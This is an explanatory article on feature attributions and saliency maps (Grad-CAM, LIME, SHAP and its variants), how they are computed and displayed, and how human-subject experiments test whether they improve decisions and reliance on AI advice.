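# Feature attribution and saliency maps in human decision-making experiments

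## What feature attributions are and what they promise a decision maker

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of one input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the columns of a table or the words of a text. Software usually presents the scores as colours over the picture (a heatmap, or saliency map), as a bar chart, or as highlighted words. Feature attribution belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the most common types of explanation in the field.

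Researchers have often recommended attributions as an aid to decisions, reasoning that a doctor or loan officer who can see what lay behind a prediction should be better able to tell whether to accept it. Experiments since the late 2010s have found that the average benefit is small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on attributions and two related kinds of explanation. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation made better decisions than people who worked without any AI, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the prediction alone. In the studies with a low risk of bias, that difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

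### Predictions and attributions

Most of these experiments use a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. The classifier gives each category a score, usually between 0 and 1, and predicts the category with the highest score. That score is its confidence. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran a photograph of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar through Google's Inception network, an image classifier. The network's scores were 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", so it wrongly predicted "electric guitar". The low confidence was some warning of the error, but the scores did not show why "electric guitar" ranked first.

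A feature attribution is meant to give the reason for a model's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. For a photograph classified as "electric guitar", LIME divided the image into patches and greyed out all but those that counted most towards that label. The fretboard, which electric and acoustic guitars both have, remained visible. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. This late stage of processing still preserves roughly where things are in the picture. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the heatmap for "boxer" covers the dog.

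For a loan application, the attribution lists how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. Suppose a lender's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20 per cent and one particular applicant's at 35 per cent. SHAP, a family of methods that divide a prediction among its features using a rule from cooperative game theory, splits up the 15-point difference. High existing debt might add 12 points and two missed payments 9, while a long spell in the same job subtracts 6. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed the scores so that adding them to a base value, here 20 per cent, gives the model's output.

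Attributions for a product review can be shown by highlighting words in the review itself. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had a classifier label beer reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that most influenced the label. One version highlighted only the words that favoured the prediction. Another also highlighted the words for the opposite label, in a second colour, so that a reader who saw praise in the first sentence would be less likely to miss criticism at the end.

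In all these cases the scores describe the model. Two missed payments add nine points because the lender's model calculates risk that way. The nine points don't show whether missed payments really make this applicant a worse prospect, so the person deciding on the loan has to know that from other sources.

### From attribution to decision

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated attribution with a model that predicts flu. The display lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor knows the signs of flu and can use this list to judge whether the prediction is well founded. Bansal and colleagues describe the related hope that a nonsensical explanation will make the person wary of the prediction.

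Feature attributions are meant to help a decision maker accept a model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. The attribution is supposed to show which features the model used. The person then compares them with the features that ought to matter, accepting the prediction if the two agree and rejecting it if they do not. Each of these steps relies on an assumption.

An attribution shows what the model used only if it is faithful, meaning that its scores accurately reflect what drove the output. Methods such as LIME replace a complicated model with a simpler approximation, which may leave out some of what the original model does. Baer and colleagues note that different methods can produce conflicting attributions, and that users cannot check whether the attributions they receive are correct.

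The person must also read the display correctly, but a heatmap can be read in several ways. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, points out that the maps show which area is relevant but not what the model does with the information there. For example, a bright patch at the top of a lighthouse could mean that the lamp mattered, or the railing, or the outline of the tower against the sky.

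People also need some knowledge of the task to compare what the model uses with what ought to matter. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes this point formally. It distinguishes the rule that yields the true answers from the rule the model has learned; the model errs wherever the two differ. An explanation derives only from the model's rule, so people with no intuitions about the task can learn from it how the model behaves, but not where it goes wrong. For a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, a useful intuition might be that older people reoffend less. In experiments with simulated predictions, participants agreed with the model more often when the set-up deprived them of their intuitions, and also when the explanation matched the intuitions they had. Since intuitions can be mistaken, a match may reassure people for no good reason.

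Even a knowledgeable person who reads a faithful attribution correctly can use it to judge an answer only if sensible features go with right answers and odd features with wrong ones. The guitar photograph is a counterexample, because a fretboard is a sensible thing to pick out and the answer was still wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI answers that a maze has a way through and the display marks the route, which anyone can follow much faster than they could solve the maze. A list of influential features rarely allows such a check, since knowing that debt raised an applicant's risk score does not settle whether this applicant will repay. Fok and Weld do grant that attributions occasionally help, when the features are so plainly out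 of place that the person can disregard the prediction. Their disagreement with Ribeiro and colleagues is thus largely about how often a model's mistakes show in the features it used.

Last, people have to treat the attribution as evidence that could count against the prediction, but they may find it reassuring instead. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

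*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation has no value to an ideal reasoner who already sees the input and the prediction and knows how they relate to the truth. Software computes the explanation from that same input and prediction, so it cannot contain any further information about the case. People cannot extract all the information in an X-ray or a table of thirty columns, and an attribution may help them extract more of it. Any benefit must come from making up for these human limits, and it takes experiments with people to find out whether attributions do so.

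### Trust in a prediction and trust in a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use, two decisions that the word "trust" tends to conflate. The guitar photograph illustrates the difference. The network's prediction was false, but they thought the highlighted fretboard should still raise a viewer's trust in the network, because it showed that the network was not responding to something absurd.

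The reverse also happens. One of their text classifiers sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94 per cent of unseen messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent. It was therefore reasonable to accept most of its predictions about the original messages, but not to use it elsewhere. The best-known case of this kind is the same paper's classifier of huskies and wolves, which relied on the snow in the background.

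Different people usually make the two decisions. A loan officer has one application and one attribution, and must approve or reject the loan. A data scientist, who builds and checks models, can look for patterns across many attributions, test a suspected pattern on new data and retrain the model. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish decision makers, who want the true answer, from developers, who want to know where the model errs.

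Decision makers also differ in background knowledge. A domain expert such as a radiologist knows what should matter in a scan but may know little about how a heatmap's colours are produced. A data scientist may know the method in detail but be unable to read the scan. Lay users have only everyday knowledge, which is enough for beer reviews and photographs of dogs but may not be enough for credit risk. Most of the evidence comes from lay users. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them had novices as participants.

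### Overreliance, underreliance and team accuracy

Trust is an attitude that people can report in a questionnaire, while reliance is the behaviour of taking the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis stress that one is a poor guide to the other, since people sometimes rely on a system they do not much trust. Experiments on decisions therefore record what participants do with each answer the AI gives.

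Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. For example, a walker over-relies on a plant-identification app if he picks lily of the valley to eat because the app labelled it wild garlic. Underreliance means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, as when someone ignores a correct fraud warning on an email and clicks the link. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with an AI's help. If a shopkeeper uses a classifier to help spot fakes among 100 customer reviews and judges 70 of the reviews correctly, team accuracy is 70 per cent.

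Team accuracy matters most in practice, but it may not show how people achieved it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes that the same gain in accuracy can come from accepting correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart. Suppose the shopkeeper's classifier labels 80 of the 100 reviews correctly. Each review is either genuine or fake, so rejecting a wrong answer always produces a right one.

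| What the shopkeeper does | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the prediction alone | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| Sees an attribution and accepts more of everything | 75 | 15 | 80% |
| Sees an attribution and discriminates better | 65 | 5 | 80% |

In this invented example, both attributions raise team accuracy by ten points, but one makes overreliance worse. A shopkeeper who accepted every answer without reading any reviews would also reach 80 per cent accuracy.

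Bansal and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, complementary performance, which requires the team to do better than either the person or the AI alone. Teams seldom meet this standard. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on work with generative AI, with and without explanations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone.

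### How the methods spread

LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP all appeared in 2016 and 2017, and all three were presented as ways to give people well-founded trust in models. The papers tested them on small groups of people, in tasks unlike real decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, to choose between two text classifiers. There were 100 workers in each condition, and they mostly picked the classifier that did better on new material. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 crowd workers visualisations from two image networks that had made the same correct prediction. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 points with a sharpened form of Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with an older method. Lundberg and Lee gave groups of 30 and 52 people toy problems, such as how to divide winnings among three men, and found that SHAP's scores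 were closer to the participants' answers than rival methods' scores were.

None of these tests asked anyone to decide a case using a prediction that might be wrong. To test trust in single predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users. They randomly marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that real users could recognise such features. That assumption is one of those that most need testing.

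The methods still spread, and by 2024 Grad-CAM alone had more than 20,000 citations, according to Müller. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, or 0.7 per cent, included a study with human participants.

When researchers began to study decisions, they at first found that people with an AI and its explanations did better than people alone. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI alone could do better than both. In one such experiment, on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with the AI 74.6 per cent, and the AI alone 87.0 per cent. Anything that moved participants closer to the AI's answers, including blind deference, would have raised their score. To tell deference from judgment, experimenters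 need a prediction-only condition, a control group that sees the AI's prediction without an attribution. Bansal and colleagues also selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that following it blindly would gain them little.

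## How attributions are computed and displayed

Most attribution methods estimate how much a model's output would change if a feature were absent. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) showed that 26 methods work this way. They differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they analyse and how they summarise the feature's influence. An image classifier cannot process a photograph with missing pixels, and a lender's model needs a number in the debt column, so the software must replace whatever it removes. The choice of replacement affects the scores. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM measure the output's sensitivity to small changes instead of removing features.

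### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated how fast an image network's score for a class would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. Their formula for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, and $I_{ijk}$ is the brightness of the pixel in colour channel $k$ (red, green or blue). The derivative is the rate at which the score changes with that brightness. The software takes the derivative's absolute value in each channel and keeps the largest of the three. A single backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for every pixel, so the calculation is very quick.

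The idea of using derivatives to measure a pixel's importance comes from simpler models. If a model added up weighted pixels, the derivatives would be the weights, and a large weight would mark an important pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, so its derivatives describe its behaviour only for images almost identical to the photograph.

The formula itself discards some information. It drops the sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. It also takes the maximum over the color channels, which hides whether the network responded to red, green or blue.

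A gradient map measures how the output responds to small changes in a feature, so it can miss features whose removal would change the output a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model with one feature $x$ and the output $1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so a gradient map would show the feature as almost irrelevant there. The same can happen with a network that is already certain of its answer, because a small change to any pixel makes little difference to the output.

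A method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the slopes along a path from a baseline image to the real one:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula, $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. For the curve above, the formula gives the full 0.993. But the baseline represents missing input, and many programs use a black image for it. A pixel that is black in the photograph equals its baseline and so gets a score of zero, even if it is part of the dark nose by which the network recognised a dog.

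### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the network's internal calculations. A convolutional layer contains many filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern, and it records every filter's responses in a coarse grid laid over the picture. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of filter $k$ in one cell of the grid, Selvaraju and colleagues compute

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\quad L^c_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

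The first formula computes each filter's weight by taking the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to the filter's response in each cell and averaging over all $Z$ cells. A filter for pointed ears might get a large positive weight for "tiger cat" and a negative one for "boxer". For each cell, the second formula multiplies every filter's response by that filter's weight, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero.

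Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because those areas probably belong to other classes. When they left them in, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. Removing them makes evidence against the class look the same as irrelevance. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "tiger cat" leaves the dog blank whether the dog lowered the score or had no effect on it.

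Grad-CAM does not remove anything from the picture either. A zero means only that the weighted responses in that cell did not favour the class. Unlike SHAP values, Grad-CAM values do not add up to the class score. Because Grad-CAM averages the derivatives, each filter gets one weight for the whole picture, although a pattern may raise the score in one place and lower it in another. Sarpong and Commey note that the map can therefore misrepresent the prediction, and that a variant called HiResCAM omits the averaging for this reason.

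Occlusion instead covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the score drops. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps look very similar to occlusion maps and take far less computation, because it runs the network forward once and partly backward once.

### LIME

LIME needs no access to the classifier's internal calculations. For a photograph, the software first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It then makes a large number of copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out and runs each copy through the classifier. Finally, it looks for the weights $w$ that make this sum as small as possible:

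$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w\cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The list $z'$ has a 1 for every patch that an altered copy keeps and a 0 for every patch it loses, and $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for that copy. The weights of the kept patches should add up to roughly that output. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes copies count for less the further they are from the original. $D$ measures that distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls as the distance grows. The fitted weights are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues also capped the number of nonzero weights, using ten for photographs. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

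To remove part of an input, LIME greys out patches of an image or deletes words from a text. Greying out barely changes some patches, such as overcast sky, so LIME may give them a low weight even if the classifier relies on them. Heavily greyed photographs are also unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so its outputs for them may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary photographs.

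Since the copies are random, two runs on the same photograph can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because distant copies count for little, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Whoever sets up the software also has to choose $\sigma$, which determines how far from the original the fit should hold.

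### Shapley values

SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. When applied to a prediction, the rule adds the features one at a time and measures how much each changes the output. That change may depend on which features were added earlier, so the rule averages it over every possible order.

Suppose a lender's model gives a risk score of 70 to an applicant with high debt and a history of late payments. The score would be 10 with neither factor, 30 with high debt alone, and 20 with late payments alone.

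| Order | Debt adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first, then late payments | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 40 (from 30 to 70) |
| Late payments first, then debt | 50 (from 20 to 70) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 35 | 25 |

The two values sum to 60, the rise from 10 to 70. Removing late payments would leave only high debt and lower the score by 40, to 30. An applicant told that late payments "contributed 25 points" would therefore be wrong to expect a score of 45 without them.

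The gap comes from an interaction between the two factors. Debt alone adds 20 points and late payments alone add 10, but together they add 60, so 30 points arise only from the combination. The Shapley rule splits those 30 points equally, which gives debt 35 points and late payments 25. Removing either factor eliminates all 30 points from the combination.

The general formula for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

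Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set of features already added, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which the features before $i$ are exactly those in $S$.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given $v$, this is the only way of scoring features that meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's scores may not meet these conditions. In the lending example, suppose LIME's distance weights give almost no weight to the copy with neither factor. The fit then has to match only the other three scores, 70, 30 and 20, and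 it assigns 50 points to debt and 40 to late payments. Each is the amount the score would fall if that factor alone were removed, but they add up to 90, while the two factors together raise the score by only 60.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows rapidly with the number of features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and the software needs the model's output for each. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It fits a weighted sum of the features, as LIME does, but the fit gives more weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly complete. Lundberg and Lee chose this weighting so that a fit to all the subsets would give the exact Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, which are common in lending and fraud detection, a later algorithm called TreeSHAP calculates the exact values quickly.

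### Four ways of leaving a feature out

The proof takes $v(S)$ as given, but someone has to decide what the lender's model outputs when it "does not have" the applicant's debt. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that researchers have done this in several ways, so the same prediction has many different Shapley values despite the uniqueness result. An even simpler invented model, without any interaction, shows this. It adds one point for every £1,000 of debt and ten points for every late payment, and the lender approves scores of 35 or less. The applicant owes £30,000 and has paid late twice, so the score is 50.

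| Variant | What replaces a missing feature | Starting score | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | No debt, no late payments | 0 | +30 | +20 |
| Marginal | Values from all applicants (average £25,000 and 0.5 late payments) | 30 | +5 | +15 |
| Conditional | Values from applicants who share the features already known | 30 | +9 | +11 |
| Counterfactual | The same applicant with £15,000 of debt, who would be approved | 35 | +15 | 0 |

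Debt comes first in two rows and late payments in the other two. All four rankings are correct because each compares the applicant with a different baseline. The applicant's debt is large compared with zero debt, but only slightly above average.

The fixed baseline requires the least computation, since it needs only one run of the model for each subset. However, tables rarely have a neutral value to use as the baseline. For example, zero is a plausible reference for debt but not for age.

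The marginal variant, which many papers call interventional, fills in the missing values from other people's records, whether or not they fit the rest of the applicant's data, and averages the outputs. This can create people who could not exist, such as the "teenage grandmothers" mentioned in *Rational Shapley Values* (2021). The training data contained no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be erratic. According to Sarpong and Commey, someone could exploit this to hide discrimination. A model can discriminate against real applicants but not against the artificial ones that LIME and Kernel SHAP construct, so the attribution does not reveal the discrimination.

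The conditional variant avoids impossible people by drawing the missing values only from applicants who match on the known features. In the invented data, applicants who owe £30,000 have an average of 1.5 late payments, so knowing the debt alone raises the expected score from 30 to 45, and part of the credit for late payments passes to debt. A feature can even receive credit when the model ignores it. For example, if a postcode predicts income and the model uses only income, the postcode still gets credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether this is a virtue or a paradox. A regulator looking for indirect discrimination may want to know how well the postcode predicts the result, but the attribution is misleading for a developer who wants to know what the model calculates.

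*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice of variant depends on the purpose, with marginal values suited to questions about the model and conditional values to questions about the world that the data describe. For example, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that conditional values better identified the variables truly at work in gene expression data from a blood cancer. This advice does not settle which variant to show a loan officer, who needs to judge both the model and the applicant.

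A chart labeled "SHAP" may show either conditional or marginal values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as conditional, but to make the calculation practical they assumed that the features were independent, which turns conditional values into marginal ones. Kernel SHAP still gives marginal values by default, and TreeSHAP offers a version of each.

Counterfactual variants compare the applicant with cases that got a different result. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes them because ordinary Shapley values do not suggest what a person could change to get a different decision. In the table, the comparison case has less debt but the same payment record, because the applicant cannot undo past late payments. Late payments therefore score zero. These scores would help an applicant planning to reapply, but they would mislead a loan officer who took the zero to mean that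 the model did not use the payment record.

The variants differ in similar ways on real data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants in an experiment with fraud analysts and other participants, and also measured how similarly the variants ordered the features. Two marginal variants gave largely the same order, but a baseline of zero gave an order unlike that of the variants built from real data. Conditional values spread the credit over more features and changed more when the input changed slightly.

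Switching methods can also change the order of the features. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

### From scores to a heatmap

After the software computes a list or grid of scores, several more decisions determine what people see. Participants in two experiments on "Grad-CAM heatmaps" can therefore see rather different pictures. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers state whether they normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded or recoloured the scores, and whether they kept the signs.

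Normalising usually means rescaling each map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. This makes faint maps visible but discards the absolute size of the scores. If the highest value is 0.9 in one map and 0.09 in another, both will have an equally vivid red spot, and a viewer who takes vivid colour to mean strong evidence will misread the second map. Some programs also clip the most extreme scores so that a few outliers don't push everything else to the bottom of the scale. The outliers then look the same as scores that are merely high.

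Grad-CAM's grid has only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, while the photograph may measure 224 by 224 pixels. The software then enlarges and smooths the grid by interpolation, which estimates the values between neighbouring cells. The result is a soft-edged blob that spreads 196 numbers over about 50,000 pixels. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so if the blob's edge follows the outline of an ear, that precision comes from the interpolation.

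Gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks. SmoothGrad reduces this by adding random noise to many copies of the photograph and averaging their gradient maps. More noise gives a smoother map, but the map then reflects the model's behaviour on the noisy copies more and on the original photograph less. Simonyan and colleagues had already averaged their maps over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture.

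A colour scale then turns the numbers into colours, often running from blue through green and yellow to red. Viewers see distinct bands in such a scale, so a small difference that crosses from yellow to red stands out more than a larger one within the blue range. The meaning of the colours is also a convention that viewers have to learn. A figure in the Grad-CAM paper uses red for high scores in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue for evidence in the occlusion maps beside them.

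Laying a heatmap over an image shows which object the colours refer to, but it also covers that object. The strongest colour hides the part the viewer most needs to inspect, such as a faint shadow on an X-ray. Making the heatmap more transparent reveals more of the image but makes differences between the scores harder to see. Placing the heatmap beside the image keeps both fully visible, although the viewer then has to match locations by eye.

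Another option is to show only the most relevant part of the image. Müller illustrates this with a photograph of a lighthouse, shown first with a full Grad-CAM heatmap and then as three cut-outs, each containing the top 5 per cent of the image according to a different method. A cut-out is easy to read and leaves the picture uncovered. But its area is always the same, whether the model relied on one small detail or on the whole scene, and regions just below the threshold look the same as irrelevant ones.

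However it is displayed, a heatmap shows only which regions of an image influenced the model's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so highlighting patches cannot convey it. A viewer who saw a highlighted bicycle might conclude that the model had recognised an old bicycle, when it had relied on the tint.

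### Bar charts and highlighted words

For tabular data, a bar chart usually lists the features with the largest scores, with bars pointing right for features that raised the output and left for those that lowered it. The chart preserves the sign and relative size of these scores, which many heatmaps lose, but its main drawback is that it leaves out the other features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed participants the top four of the 54 features in their fraud data. If those four bars total 20 points and each of the other 50 features adds 0.4, the hidden features contribute another 20 points. Unless the chart has a bar for "all other features", the reader cannot tell whether a prediction depends on four features or on many small contributions.

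Their display also turned scores into short sentences, such as "Age value of 70 is high". A sentence like this is easier to read than a bar, but it leaves out how many points the age contributed and whether it raised or lowered the risk.

A bar chart also does not show interactions, even when it includes every feature. The first lending model gives bars of 35 for debt and 25 for late payments. A second model that starts at 10 and always adds 35 points for high debt and 25 for late payments would produce the same chart for this applicant. Removing the late payments would lower the score by 40 points under the first model and by 25 under the second. A loan officer could not tell from the chart how much the score would change if the late payments turned out to be a clerical error.

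Researchers have developed scores for pairs of features that would show the difference. But 54 features form 1,431 pairs, so a display would again have to leave most of them out.

Highlighted words show the same limitation more visibly, because a word's meaning depends so much on its neighbours. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.2 for being positive, largely because of the phrase "not good". With both words removed, the score would be 0.5. With only "good" kept, it would be 0.9, and with only "not" kept, 0.4. The Shapley values are −0.4 for "not" and +0.1 for "good", so the display would shade "good" lightly in the colour for praise. Yet deleting "good" would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.4, so anyone who reads the shading as the word's effect in its sentence would get the direction wrong.

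LIME's version for text also ignores position. It represents a text as a list of the words it contains, and removing a word removes it everywhere. If a review calls a watch "cheap for what you get" and later complains that the strap "feels cheap", both occurrences of "cheap" receive the same score and the same shade. Many language models split words into fragments, so the software has to combine the fragments' scores before it can colour whole words. It may add the scores or take the largest, and the display doesn't show which.

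Shading can also mark only words that appear in the text, so it can't show when an omission matters. For example, a restaurant review that praises the view, the music and the waiters may be lukewarm because it never mentions the food.

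## How experiments test whether an attribution helps

Researchers test whether an attribution helps by giving people a task, showing the attribution to only some of them, and comparing the two groups' answers. The outcome depends a good deal on the task and on what the comparison group sees instead.

### Five tasks

Most experiments use one of five tasks, illustrated here with an invented classifier of bird photographs.

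| Task | What participants see | What they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | A photograph, the label "chaffinch" and a heatmap | Is the label right? |
| Decide with advice | The same | Which species is this? |
| Pick the correct prediction | A photograph and four heatmaps, each for a different species | Which of the four is right? |
| Forward simulation | A photograph and a heatmap, without the label | What will the classifier answer? |
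| Recommend or refuse | Many photographs with their labels and heatmaps | Should anyone use this classifier? |

Asking participants to accept or reject a prediction is the most direct test of reliance, because every answer shows whether they followed the AI. Experimenters can therefore count overreliance and underreliance separately. But the task makes every participant judge the prediction, whereas a busy radiologist may barely glance at it. Participants can also reject an answer without having a better one, for example if they are sure that a bird is not a chaffinch but don't know what it is.

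When participants make the decision themselves, they can ignore both the AI's advice and the heatmap, as people can at work. Researchers can calculate the team's accuracy from the final answers, but they have more difficulty telling what produced those answers, because a participant who says "chaffinch" may have followed the AI or already known the bird.

In one type of experiment, participants see a heatmap for each of several possible predictions and pick the correct prediction. This tests whether the heatmap for the right answer looks different from the others. HIVE (2022) gave the options labels such as "class 1" instead of names, so that participants had to rely on the heatmaps. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, but people can easily beat that if they can also recognise what is in the photograph. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) asked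 33 people to pick a bird's species from four candidates. Participants picked correctly 40.4 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 43.4 per cent with the paper's new method. The pilot did not test people with the photograph alone, so it is unclear whether any of the explanations helped. A working system tends to show only its top prediction, by name, so this task cannot show whether a convincing heatmap would lead people to accept a wrong answer.

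Forward simulation tests whether people understand how the model behaves. This matters more to a developer than to a decision maker, since a participant may correctly predict that the classifier will label a bird a chaffinch without knowing whether it is one. Results can also differ between sets of images. In three forward simulation experiments that Müller describes, all with the same instructions, heatmaps helped people detect a biased model and learn how a model distinguished similar leaves, but did not help them understand why a model confused similar animals.

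Some experiments ask people to recommend or refuse a model, or to choose between two text classifiers, as Ribeiro and colleagues did. These decisions test trust in the model as a whole, but they don't show whether people would notice a single wrong prediction. Such experiments also need to include sound models, because otherwise people who distrusted every model would appear to be good at finding faults.

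### Proxy tasks

Experiments with realistic decisions are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a proxy task, a simpler one whose results they hope will carry over. Forward simulation is a common proxy task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such results do carry over, using photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75 per cent of the time.

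In the proxy experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's answer available. One kind of explanation showed four plates that were similar according to the AI, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so neither experiment used heatmaps.

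In the proxy task, people predicted 64 per cent of the AI's answers correctly with either kind of explanation, and 62 per cent preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In the decision experiment, 63 per cent preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 48 per cent of the time with ingredient lists and 63 per cent of the time with similar plates. The proxy task's accuracy scores did not reveal this gap, and most people in the decision experiment preferred the explanation that was worse at exposing the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

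They suspect that the reason is mental effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but they can judge a plate of food without doing so. Participants in the proxy experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, and those in the decision experiment may have accepted the AI's answer to avoid the work. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the proxy experiment had.

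These experiments do not show that heatmaps would produce the same reversal. The task seems to matter for heatmaps too, since Müller found in a review of 68 studies that they helped more often when participants answered questions about the AI than when they classified the image. In about 54 per cent of those studies, participants answered questions only about the AI.

Many papers that introduced attribution methods in 2026 used tests that were even less like making a decision. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) studied models that match images with words. A heatmap for such a model may highlight a dog when the word is "cat". They showed 200 people heatmaps made with and without their correction and asked which class the model was focusing on. Participants also rated their confidence and, after learning the correct class, their trust in the explanation.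 The correction improved all three measures, so it made the heatmaps easier to read, but participants never had to judge whether the model was right.

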